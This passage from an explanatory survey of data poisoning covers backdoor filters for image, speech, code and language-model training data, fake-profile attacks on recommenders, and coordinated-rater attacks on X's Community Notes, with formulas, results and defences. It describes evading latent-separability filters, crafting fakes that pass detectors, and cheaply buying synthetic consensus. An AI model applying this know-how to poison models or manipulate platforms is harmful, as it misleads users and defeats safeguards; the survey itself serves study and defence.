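| 1 | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 |

In the third row, the spectral filter made the attack more successful because it removed genuine images and left the poison. Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison when CIFAR-10 contained 250 poisoned images, but they used other pairs of classes, so the filter's success seems to depend on details such as the choice of classes. The clustering column probably understates how well activation clustering works, since Hayase and colleagues used a simplified version that removes a random selection of images from the suspect cluster.

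SPECTRE's results are experimental, and the theory behind its covariance estimate does not cover them. The theorem assumes normally distributed data and requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With 50 dimensions and 5 per cent poison, that is a million examples, ignoring constants, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on a different kind of attack and found that it worked on some datasets but could not separate the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10.

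### Attackers who know the filter

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that an adaptive attacker can make poisoned examples resemble genuine ones inside the trained network. They confirmed that the two separate under a wide range of existing attacks, then designed new attacks that suppress the separation and still plant a working backdoor. Defences that rely on the separation performed poorly against the new attacks. In 2018 Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way around their filter, because an attacker who supplies only data does not control how the defender trains the network and so cannot easily disguise her examples inside it.

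Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no filter can work without some assumption, because a trigger need not differ from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats, leaving the labels correct, and the trained network tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on untouched data classify the picture as a tennis ball. Clustering methods have the same difficulty telling a forged cluster from a small genuine one.

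Their own method assumes instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the network's output on other examples that have it. If an attack breaks this assumption, some natural feature would make an even better trigger. To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 networks for each setting, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. They then searched for a group of examples that strongly support one another.

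They tested the method on perturbation attacks. In one setting with 1.5 per cent poison, the undefended network classified 19.9 per cent of triggered images correctly. This figure was 19.7 per cent after activation clustering, 20.2 after SPECTRE, 31.0 after spectral signatures and 85.1 after the new method. In all eight settings, the new method brought accuracy on triggered images to between 83 and 85 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images by up to about three percentage points. An earlier defence by Jin and others, which also evaluates examples by their effect on the model, did about as well in seven of the eight settings.

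A trigger's strength can be hard to measure when much of the data is poisoned. In one setting where 5 per cent of the images were poisoned, a sample of half the dataset already contained so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger appeared to have no strength. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on smaller samples, but they noticed the problem by comparing their estimates with the known list of poisoned images, which a defender would not have. They tested standard attacks but not attacks designed around their method.

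### A clap over a spoken word

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses clustering differently, on one-second recordings of speech commands. In its main test, a perturbation attack, the attacker adds a quiet clap to 10 per cent of the recordings in a large class of miscellaneous words and changes their label to "left". Without a defence, the classifier labels 99.75 per cent of test recordings from that class as "left" when they contain the clap.

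Their filter learns its representation without using the labels, so it doesn't learn to associate a clap with the label "left". K-means sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters, and the filter discards any recording whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster. A miscellaneous word with a quiet clap is usually grouped with similar words, where its false label is in the minority. After a second round of clustering on a refined representation, the filter had removed 99.72 per cent of the poisoned recordings and 5.5 per cent of the genuine ones. The attack's success rate fell to 0.25 per cent, the same as with a perfect filter.

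The attack still succeeded 99.26 per cent of the time after activation clustering and 99.51 per cent after spectral signatures. This is largely because most of the recordings labelled "left" were poisoned, while both filters, which date from 2018, were designed to find a poisoned minority. The miscellaneous words make up 63 per cent of the dataset, so poisoning a tenth of them added 5,407 recordings to a class with only 3,577 genuine ones. The spectral filter removed 70 per cent of the poison, but about 1,600 poisoned recordings remained, and Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen can be enough.

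The study did not test an adaptive attacker, but one of its variations shows how such an attacker might succeed. When the clap was raised from 10 to 50 per cent of full volume, the filter removed only 0.02 per cent of the poisoned recordings, or about one recording, and the attack worked 99.51 per cent of the time. The loud clap probably dominated the representation and made the poisoned recordings form their own clusters, where "left" was the majority label. The study compares its filter only with filters from 2018, so it doesn't show how it compares with SPECTRE or newer defences. Backdoors in deep clustering models also work on networks that learn without labels.

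### Code, medical images and language models

K-means always returns two clusters, even when the data is clean, and recent work still has to deal with the resulting false alarms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two filters for medical images, considers the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35 per cent of the class. This rule reduces the false alarms but does not eliminate them.

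The results are worse for models that write code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on three models with 5 to 20 per cent poison and no trigger. The filter either missed many poisoned examples or discarded much of the clean data, and it raised many false alarms even on datasets with no poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that backdoor attacks on code models, which do use a trigger, worked every time with only 1 per cent poison.

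The poisoned share can be even smaller in the training data of large language models. Mohus and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and others that roughly 250 poisoned documents can change a model's behaviour, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. In a class of 5,000 examples, 250 is about 5 per cent, but in a dataset of a million documents it is 0.025 per cent, and the spectral filter's guarantee would require the means to be 155σ apart instead of 11σ. Both filters from 2018 also begin by sorting the examples by label, and most text used to train language models has no labels.

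## How do fake users steer a recommender built on matrix completion?

An attacker can make a recommender suggest her product to a group of people by inventing users who seem to share the group's tastes and who rate the product highly. She can do this because anyone who opens an account can add a row to the table of ratings. Researchers call these invented users fake profiles, and older papers call the attack shilling.

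### How one rating moves an item

A common way to fit the latent factors is to hold the users' factors fixed while fitting the items', then do the reverse, and repeat until little changes. While the users' factors are fixed, each item's factor depends only on that item's own ratings. Shams and Leith (2024), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, use this fact to study how attacks spread. Finding the factor of item j is a regression of its ratings on the factors of the users who gave them:

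$$v_j=\Big(\sum_{i}u_iu_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i}r_{ij}\,u_i$$

The sums run over the users who have rated the item, and λ is the penalty that keeps the factors small. With one latent factor and no penalty, the formula becomes

$$v=\frac{\sum_i u_i r_i}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

Suppose 20 honest users have rated a film, ten with a factor of +1 and ten with a factor of −1. The ratings are centred, so 0 is an average rating, and all 20 users gave the film 0. Its factor is therefore 0. An attacker now adds five fake users with a factor of +1, who all rate the film +2:

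$$v=\frac{5\times 1\times 2}{25}=0.4$$

The predicted rating is the user's factor times the item's. It rises from 0 to 0.4 for the ten honest users whose factor is +1 and falls to −0.4 for the other ten.

The example leaves out the penalty, which would weaken the attack a little. With λ = 5, the film's factor would be 0.33. It also leaves out the intercept, a number that many recommenders learn for each item and add to every user's prediction for that item. With an intercept, the prediction would rise to 0.67 for the first ten users and stay at 0 for the others. The fall for the second group therefore comes from leaving out the intercept, but the attack still affects the two groups very differently. Community Notes, X's programme for adding context to misleading posts, uses the intercept to choose which notes to show.

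The attacker cannot set a fake user's factor directly. The recommender computes it by the same kind of regression from the fake's ratings of other items, called filler items. If a fake rates 20 films with factors of +1 or −1 exactly as a user at +1 would, its factor is 1. After the target film's factor moves to 0.4, the fake's rating of +2 for that film raises the fake's factor only to 1.03, so further rounds of fitting hardly change the result.

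### Profiles made by hand

The early attacks used simple rules to build fake profiles. Lam and Riedl described random and average profiles in 2004, and a 2007 analysis by Mobasher and colleagues also covers bandwagon and segment profiles. All four give the target item the highest rating and differ in their filler items. Definitions vary slightly, and the first three below broadly follow *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

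| Profile | Filler items | Ratings for them | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chosen at random | Close to the average of all ratings | The overall average and spread |
| Average | Chosen at random | Close to each item's own average | The average and spread for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Some popular items, the rest at random | High for the popular items, otherwise as in a random profile | Which items are popular |
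| Segment | Favourites of one group, the rest at random | High for the favourites, low for the rest | A few items that the group likes |

In the example with 20 honest users, a random profile would have a factor close to 0, because its ratings follow neither group's tastes. An average profile would too if the two groups disagreed about every film, because their ratings would cancel out in each film's average. Such fakes have almost no effect on the target film unless the model includes an intercept, in which case five of them raise the prediction for all 20 honest users by 0.4. Only a segment profile gets a factor near +1 and so favours one group.

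Real users agree more than these two groups do, and the average profile often works well. Shams and Leith point out that attacks requiring much more knowledge of the recommender did only slightly better in two earlier studies.

### Calculating the fake ratings

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, replaced the recipes with an optimisation problem. The attacker may add a limited number of users, each of whom rates a limited number of items within the permitted range. If M holds the honest ratings and F the fake ones, she solves a problem with two levels:

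$$\max_F\;R\big(\hat M(F)\big)\quad\text{where }\hat M(F)\text{ is the prediction after fitting to }M\text{ and }F$$

R measures the attacker's gain. In an availability attack, R is the total squared change in the predictions for items that honest users have not rated. In an integrity attack, R is the sum of the predicted ratings for her chosen item. She can also subtract the first measure from the second to promote her item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

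The attack starts with random fake ratings and fits the recommender to the combined data. It then calculates how a small change in each fake rating would affect R, moves each one in the direction that helps the attacker, resets any rating outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and fits the recommender again. The effect on R is hard to calculate because the predictions come from a fitting algorithm, so there is no simple formula to differentiate.

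Li and colleagues instead differentiate the conditions that hold once the algorithm has finished. For each item, the factor then satisfies

$$\lambda v_j=\sum_i (r_{ij}-u_i\cdot v_j)\,u_i$$

where the sum includes the fake users. This is the regression again. If a fake user with factor u changes its rating of item j slightly, the item's factor changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial r}=\Big(\sum_i u_iu_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}u$$

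In the example the rate is 1/25, so a fake user who could raise its rating from 2 to 3 would add 0.04 to the film's factor. The calculation is approximate because it treats the honest users' factors as constant.

The team also attacked nuclear-norm minimisation, which looks for a complete table X that fits the known ratings and has a small sum of singular values, the same measure of low rank that principal component pursuit uses. This problem has no false optima for an algorithm to get stuck in, but the penalty has no ordinary derivative where a singular value is zero. Li and colleagues therefore write X in terms of its singular vectors and singular values. If u and v are the rows of singular vectors that belong to a user and an item, every known rating at the solution satisfies

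$$r_{ij}-x_{ij}=\lambda\,(u_i\cdot v_j+w_{ij})$$

Here w is an entry of a matrix that is perpendicular to the singular vectors of X and has no singular value above 1. Differentiating this condition gives small regressions for the users and items, much as before.

The basic attack chooses each fake user's items at random, which a defender can notice because real people watch some films far more than others. In a second version, the attacker draws her fake ratings from a distribution that favours both normal behaviour and a high gain:

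$$p(F)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j}\frac{(f_{ij}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\beta R\Big)$$

ξ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest ratings for each item, and β sets the balance. If R grows by g for each unit added to a particular rating, the most likely value of that rating is ξ + βσ²g. The fakes therefore depart furthest from the average on items about which honest users disagree, where an odd rating is least conspicuous. The attacker samples from this distribution by adding random noise to each gradient step, and keeps only the strongest ratings for each fake user.

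Li and colleagues tested both versions on MovieLens, a public dataset of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 people. Both raised the prediction error and the rating of a chosen film more than random fakes did. The basic version did slightly more damage, but a statistical test could distinguish its fake users from real ones by the films they rated. The same test found no clear difference between real users and the imitating version's fakes when β was 0.6, although a different test might. The attacks on nuclear-norm minimisation gave similar results on a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films. In all these experiments the attacker knew the ratings, the algorithm and its settings.

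### Getting into the top ten

Raising an item's predicted rating may gain the attacker nothing, because users see only the items with the highest predictions. If a user is shown ten items and the tenth has a predicted rating of 4.2, raising the target's prediction from 4.1 to 4.3 gets it shown, but raising it from 1 to 4 does not. Yet the second change adds 15 times as much to a sum of predicted ratings.

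Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, aim at the list itself. For each real user, they compare the target t with every item i now on the user's list and minimise the total of

$$g(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut})/b}}$$

With the paper's setting of b = 0.01, an item 0.05 ahead of the target adds 0.99 to the total, and one 0.05 behind adds 0.007. The total is therefore close to the number of listed items ahead of the target. It changes steeply only when the target is within a few hundredths of a listed item, so the attack concentrates on users whose lists the target is close to entering.

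The attack builds one fake user at a time. It treats the ratings as continuous numbers while it optimises them, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. It uses the 20 items with the largest values as filler items, then discards the calculated ratings and draws new ones close to each item's average. This produces an average profile with carefully chosen filler items.

Fang and colleagues also select which real users to optimise for. They estimate how much the predictions for the target item would change if a user's ratings were removed, and keep the 400 users with the largest effect. The table shows the percentage of real users who had the target item in their top ten, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. The data come from the review site Yelp and cover 11,534 users. Without an attack, the average was 0.15 per cent.

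| Fake users, relative to real ones | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' basic attack | 2.2 | 16.2 | 41.6 | 64.4 |
| List attack, 400 random users | 2.6 | 16.5 | 41.7 | 65.3 |
| List attack, all users | 6.2 | 23.0 | 43.2 | 68.1 |
| List attack, 400 influential users | 6.4 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |

With about 58 fake users, or 0.5 per cent, the attack reached some 2,600 real users, 150 times as many as before. Selecting influential users makes the problem smaller but adds little to what the attack achieves with all users. The more elaborate method helps mainly when there are few fake users. At 0.3 per cent it reaches almost three times as many people as the attack with random filler items, but at 1 per cent the difference is small. The attack still worked when the attacker knew only some of the ratings and did not know the number of latent factors. A detector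 that removed suspected fakes cut the reach of the 58 fake users from 22.6 to 4.7 per cent of real users.

### Aiming at one group

Shams and Leith study an attacker who targets one cluster of users with similar tastes and knows only the average rating that each cluster gives to each item. Her fake users, whose profiles are close to the old segment profile, rate items that the target cluster likes consistently and more than other clusters do. The recommender placed at least 90 per cent of these fake users in the target cluster.

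Because of this regression, an item is easier to promote to a cluster when few honest users in that cluster have rated it. Suppose users in cluster A have factors (1, 0) and those in cluster B have factors (0, 1). An item has five honest ratings from A and 1,000 from B, all equal to 0, and five fake users in A rate it +2. The first component of the item's factor becomes 10/10 = 1, because the ratings from B do not affect it. With 100 honest ratings from A instead of five, it would be 10/105, or about 0.1. Shams and Leith prove more generally that only honest ratings from the target cluster are guaranteed to shrink the attack's effect towards zero as they accumulate.

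They tested it on simulated users whose ratings followed the patterns in data from MovieLens and the book site Goodreads. They simulated four clusters of 250 users each and added 100 fakes, a much larger attack than Fang and colleagues needed. The factors they published for MovieLens imply that the target item's predicted rating in the target cluster rose by about 2.2 stars when five of that cluster's members had rated it, and by 0.6 when all 250 had. When all 250 users in each of the other three clusters had rated the item but nobody in the target cluster had, the rise was still about 2.5 stars.

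Making the target cluster up to four times larger, without adding ratings of the item, did not reduce the effect. The attack also affected users outside the cluster. With five honest ratings, predictions in the other three clusters rose by 1.4 to 1.5 stars. Unlike the two opposite groups in the first example, the MovieLens clusters have the same sign on several latent factors, so an item that moves towards one cluster usually also moves towards the others. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to influence one group without anybody else noticing.

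### Recommenders that use neural networks

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that combines factorisation with a neural network. Because retraining the network after every small change to a fake rating would take too long, they trained a copy of the recommender towards the state the attacker wants and used its predictions for each fake user to choose that user's filler items. Each time a fake user rates an item, the attack reduces that item's chance of being chosen again, so the target item gets links to many different items.

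In Huang and colleagues' test on a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, adding 302 fake users (5 per cent) put a randomly chosen film on the recommendation lists of 0.99 per cent of users, about 1.2 times the result of the best earlier attack. The same share of fakes reached 68 per cent in Fang and colleagues' tests on Yelp. The network may not be the main reason for the difference. Huang and colleagues' recommender records only whether a user has rated a film, so a fake user's top rating counts no more than any other rating. The MovieLens dataset also has far more honest ratings per item. An average film has 270, against 302 fakes, while an average item in the Yelp data has only 20, against 577 fakes.

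Some newer recommenders don't use the table of users and items. A generative recommender turns each item into a short code and predicts the code of the next item from a user's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) added fake histories to the training data of such a system until they made up 1 per cent of it. Histories of random items that ended with the target had almost no effect. The researchers then put a popular item, the trigger, just before the target in the fake histories. This made the target appear in the top ten more often for real histories that ended with the trigger, by 43 percentage points on one set of Amazon products, 34 on another and 10 on a collection of short videos.

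These rates apply only to users whose latest item was the trigger, so they can't be compared with the hit rates on Yelp. The full attack also chooses the items before the trigger. The attacker queries the recommender with short histories and keeps those that contain frequently recommended items and already lead to the trigger. This gained up to 16.3 percentage points over competing attacks. The attacker needs the item catalogue and the ability to submit her own histories, but no access to real users' data.

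### How many accounts on a large platform?

Studies usually give the number of fake users as a share of all users. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *IndirectAD* that attacks typically need a share of at least 1 per cent, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Fang and colleagues had succeeded with a smaller share on Yelp, but Mao and colleagues aim for 0.05 per cent, or 500 accounts per million users.

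If the target item is far from what a group of users likes, the attacker can also use a trigger item, which is easier to promote to that group. To find one, she trains a substitute recommender on part of the platform's data, tries one step of optimisation for each candidate, and picks the item that responds best. Her fake users then interact with both the trigger and the target. In a factorisation model, the trigger helps to place the fake users near the group, and they pull the target's factor towards the group.

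When fake users made up 0.1 per cent of the Amazon books data, the target item reached the top 20 for 1.14 per cent of the users tested. At 0.05 per cent, the figure was 0.38 per cent. The closest earlier attack reached nobody at either level. This is a real reduction in the number of fake users needed, but most users would still never see the item. One of the four datasets has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05 per cent is three accounts, and results with three accounts may be a poor guide to results with 500 on a site with a million users.

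The fake accounts' share of all users can also be the wrong measure. In a recommender that fits only the ratings it has, an item's factor depends on the people who rated that item. The factor of a new book with five ratings is about as easy to shift among a million users as among a thousand, which is why the larger cluster gave no protection in Shams and Leith's tests. An attacker promoting an obscure item may therefore need far fewer accounts than a percentage of all users suggests, though in a larger catalogue more items compete for the same ten places.

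The size of the platform matters more for systems that learn from clicks or purchases. The factorisation method in the test on Amazon books counts every item that a user has not interacted with as a weak "no". Suppose the first example has another 980 honest users who have not rated the film, and each counts as a rating of 0 with a weight of 0.05. They add 49 to the denominator, which lowers the film's factor from 0.4 to 0.14. In a system like this, the attacker needs more fakes as the number of users grows.

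Most of these experiments leave out other obstacles. *Spattack* (2025), which concerns recommenders that train on users' own devices, criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to all or most of the interaction data. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that profiles containing only ratings do not suit recommenders that also learn from written reviews, and proposes generating reviews too. Mao and colleagues tested their attack against some simple statistical detectors, but not against the full set of registration limits, bot detection and fraud checks that a large platform might use.

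## Can coordinated raters make Community Notes show a poor note?

In calculations on X's own data, fewer than ten ratings lifted some low-scoring notes over the core algorithm's threshold. The ratings have to come from accounts that appear to disagree with one another, and an attacker can build such accounts. The calculations leave out the further checks that X runs on top of that algorithm.

### How the algorithm scores a note

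Volunteers on X write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, a simple majority decided whether a note counted as helpful, so the side with more raters could win every dispute. In March 2022, X replaced this rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which selects notes that people with different points of view find helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Meta now uses the same kind of algorithm, and TikTok and Google run similar programmes.

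The bridging algorithm is a matrix factorisation with one latent factor. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the intercept i_u is the rater's leniency. The product of the two factors measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, which in practice is mostly political orientation. The note's intercept i_n is the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain. X shows a note only if this intercept exceeds about 0.40. Community Notes uses the intercept to make one decision for everybody, whereas a recommender uses the whole prediction to choose items for each person.

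If the raters' values are fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line. Each rating is a point whose horizontal position is the rater's factor and whose height is the rating minus μ and i_u. The line's slope is the note's factor, and its height at zero is the note's intercept. The original design penalised large intercepts more heavily (0.15) than large factors (0.03), so the fit tends to attribute a note's support to raters' viewpoints where possible.

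Suppose that μ and every rater's intercept are both 0.17, so a "helpful" rating has a height of 0.66 and a "not helpful" rating has a height of −0.34. Suppose also that the average note has ten ratings, which sets the strength of the penalties. Ten raters have a factor of −0.5 and ten have a factor of 0.5.

| Ratings | Note's intercept |
|---|---|
| All twenty rate it helpful | 0.61 |
| Ten at −0.5 rate it helpful, ten at 0.5 not helpful | 0.15 |
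| Only the ten at −0.5 rate it, all as helpful | 0.28 |

More support from the same side would not get the note in the last row shown. Its intercept stays below 0.30 no matter how many raters at −0.5 are added, because the slope accounts for most of their support.

### Disagreement made to order

The algorithm estimates a rater's viewpoint only from that rater's earlier ratings. If an account consistently rates notes the way a conservative would, the algorithm gives it a conservative's factor, whoever owns it. A fake profile in a recommender gets its factor from its filler items in much the same way. So an attacker can build accounts with opposing histories and have them all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) calls the result synthetic consensus.

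In the example where only one side supports the note, adding one account with a factor of 0.4 that rates the note as helpful raises the intercept from 0.28 to 0.48. If ten real opponents have already rated the note as not helpful, twelve such accounts are needed to pass 0.40. A note is therefore easier to promote before the other side has rated it.

Coordinated rating is an injection attack by an unusually well-informed attacker. X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so the attacker can run the factorisation herself.

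Selvam and colleagues used the public data from January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Of these notes, 7.9 per cent had the status "helpful" and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. They simulated 100 accounts, assigned them viewpoints spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and had each one rate 100 existing notes accordingly. When they reran the factorisation with these ratings, the accounts' factors ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

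They then calculated how many added ratings each note would need to pass 0.40. Trying every combination would take too long, so they added the single most effective rating, refitted the note and repeated. They included only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table gives the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings.

| Note's intercept before the attack | Attackers' factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' factors from −1 to 1 |
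|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Below 0.40 (all notes not yet helpful) | 27.2 | 31.6 |

The study's headline figure of 10.7 per cent assumes factors that some real raters have but the simulated accounts did not reach. The 7.0 per cent in the other column better reflects what the researchers showed an attacker could do. Nearly all the notes that the attack could move were just below the median. Only 0.5 per cent of the lowest quarter were movable, which implies about 13.5 per cent of the next quarter. The attack therefore works mainly on middling notes, and it failed on every note that raters had clearly rejected.

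"Poor" here also means that the algorithm gave the note a low score. Nobody checked whether the movable notes were wrong, and an accurate note can score 0.2 because one side dislikes it.

### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues found an odd property of the fitted line, which the earlier example illustrates. Ten raters at −0.5 have called a note helpful, and nobody else has rated it. The note's intercept is 0.28, and its line slopes up to the left because the fit attributes much of the support to the raters' viewpoint. If that is right, a rater at −1, further out on the same side, should like the note even more.

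If this rater calls the note not helpful, the new point lies far below the left end of the line and pulls that end down, making the line almost flat. The line still has to pass near the ten "helpful" ratings at −0.5, so its height at zero (the intercept) rises to 0.52 and the note passes the threshold. If the same rater instead calls the note helpful, the intercept rises only to 0.33.

In the model, the extreme rater's rejection is evidence that viewpoint does not explain the support, so the model attributes the support to the note itself. This happens only when the existing raters have similar viewpoints on one side and the new rater's viewpoint is more extreme in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues consider this undesirable, and it can happen without an attacker.

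### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of promoting one note as

$$C=c_m+n_v\,n_a\,c_a+n_v\,c_v$$

Here c_m is the cost of a model that predicts from a note's text how the algorithm will score it, c_a is the cost of keeping an account, and c_v is the cost of casting a rating. n_v is the number of ratings the attack needs, and n_a is the number of accounts the attacker must own for each rating that counts. The prediction model costs almost nothing. An account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and a rating takes ten seconds of work, worth about 5 cents at California's minimum wage. For ten ratings with one account each, the accounts cost $30 and the ratings 50 cents, for a total of $30.50.

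The estimate leaves out the $50 it would add, at the same rate, if each of the ten accounts first rated 100 other notes by hand, as in the simulation. It also covers only one month of phone service, although accounts must be at least six months old. But an attacker who reuses the accounts can spread these costs over many notes.

The formula is most useful for comparing defences. Making each rating slower or more tedious hardly changes the attacker's total cost, and it would discourage honest volunteers. Raising the threshold of 0.40 would delay good notes. But if only a random 1 per cent of accounts could influence any one note, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts to expect ten of them to be in that group. The total cost would then rise to about $3,000, roughly a hundred times as much.

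X has deployed a defence based on this idea, called population-sample filtering. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications or a feed of notes that need attention. The filter recalculates a note's score from these requested ratings alone, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the score from all ratings. Everyone can still rate any note, but an attacker cannot choose which of her accounts X asks. The factor of 100 was calculated for a 1 per cent sample, and Selvam and colleagues do not report how well the deployed filter stops their attack.

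### Checks outside the factorisation

X had other safeguards before this one. It looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that then scores too low must gather more ratings. Both checks make it harder to reuse accounts, so an attacker would need more accounts to promote many notes. The checks are less of an obstacle to somebody who wants to promote a single note.

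Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the factor scale. It would stop the single added account in the earlier example, but not a larger set of accounts built to have opposing rating histories.

The calculations also assume that nobody else rates the note during the attack. In reality, a note attracts more raters once X displays it, and a bad one may soon lose its status unless the attacker outweighs the new ratings too. But she may only need the note to stay up for a few hours.

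Another possible remedy is to use more latent factors. This would make an attack take more work, but an attacker could still shape an account's history along several factors. Selvam and colleagues also warn that extra factors might capture differences in humour or writing style. A note could then earn credit for winning agreement from people who differ only in their sense of humour. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps a single factor "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow.

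Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and its first author was an intern there. These ties helped get a defence into the live system before publication, but they also mean that the description of X's safeguards comes largely from the people who run them. The code and data are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. However, the team did not attack the live platform, and the study does not report how many of the movable notes would pass every check.

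### Burying good notes

Attackers could use the same method to hide displayed notes. Selvam and colleagues calculate that a few ratings could push the intercepts of many of these notes back below 0.40. In some cases X removes a note only when its intercept falls below 0.39, but this lower threshold adds little protection. The population-sample filter, as they describe it, can only withhold notes, so it would not protect one that attackers have voted down.

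In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied suppression on a larger scale. They simulated notes and raters because real data can't be used to tell which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as in X's data of June 2025. The simulated raters followed the formula that the algorithm assumes. The team ran X's open-source code on these datasets and compared its decisions with the true values.

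Even without bad raters, the code failed to publish roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the helpful notes. Sparse ratings are a likely reason, because the code missed only 1.3 per cent in a smaller test where every rater rated every note. It missed more than 80 per cent when raters differed widely in leniency.

The researchers next simulated a perturbation attack by making a random share of raters bad. Bad raters voted honestly on unhelpful notes but reversed their ratings of notes good enough to publish. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, every note the system published was unhelpful. When bad raters misbehaved only about 70 per cent of the time, more than 20 per cent of raters had to be bad to produce the same result.

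These raters did not coordinate. In another version, the raters reversed their ratings only for notes that leaned to one side. When about 20 per cent of raters did this, no helpful note from that side appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. The share of targeted notes that the code published fell from around 20 per cent to about 1 per cent.

X's algorithm tries to filter out bad raters by dropping anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked well while fewer than 10 per cent of raters were bad. Above about 12 per cent, the bad raters changed the verdicts to match their own ratings, so the filter kept them, which is another case of masking.

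Polarisation made coordinated attacks easier, as did raters' preference for notes from either their own side or the other side. Depending on the mix, bad raters had to make up 5 to 19 per cent of all raters to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes.

These percentages are not comparable with the ten ratings in Selvam and colleagues' study. X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 5 per cent would be about 58,000 people. But they would be suppressing nearly all helpful notes from one side, and in the simulation each rated only randomly assigned notes. An attacker targeting one note can have all her accounts rate it.

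Fewer people may be enough in practice, because a small minority of raters casts a disproportionate share of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran the open-source algorithm on real data with different pools of raters. A few dozen very active users often determined whether a note appeared. This result shows that the system is unstable, but not that those users acted in bad faith.

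Truong and colleagues suggest that a sudden drop in published notes from one side could serve as an alarm. This requires knowing which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's estimates of this can be poor, so a platform would need a separate way to classify notes.

### Giving some raters more weight

The basic algorithm adjusts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then gives all raters equal influence on a note's score. Two proposals from 2026 would give some raters more influence, but they differ on which raters should be trusted more.

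Judging raters by agreement may encourage them to vote for the expected winner. Since September 2022, contributors on X have had to match the eventual verdicts often enough to earn the right to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the factor scale then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. The paper interprets this as a sign that raters began voting for the expected winner, but the evidence is observational, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time.

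They propose to reward consistency instead. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each rater's ratings fall from its predictions, and fits the model again with weights

$$w_u=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_u^2}$$

where the denominator is the rater's average squared error. Somebody who disagrees with the majority in a predictable way keeps full influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predictions one week ahead had a mean error 5.7 per cent lower than the standard model's, and a median error 28 per cent lower. This was a test of prediction, with no simulated attackers.

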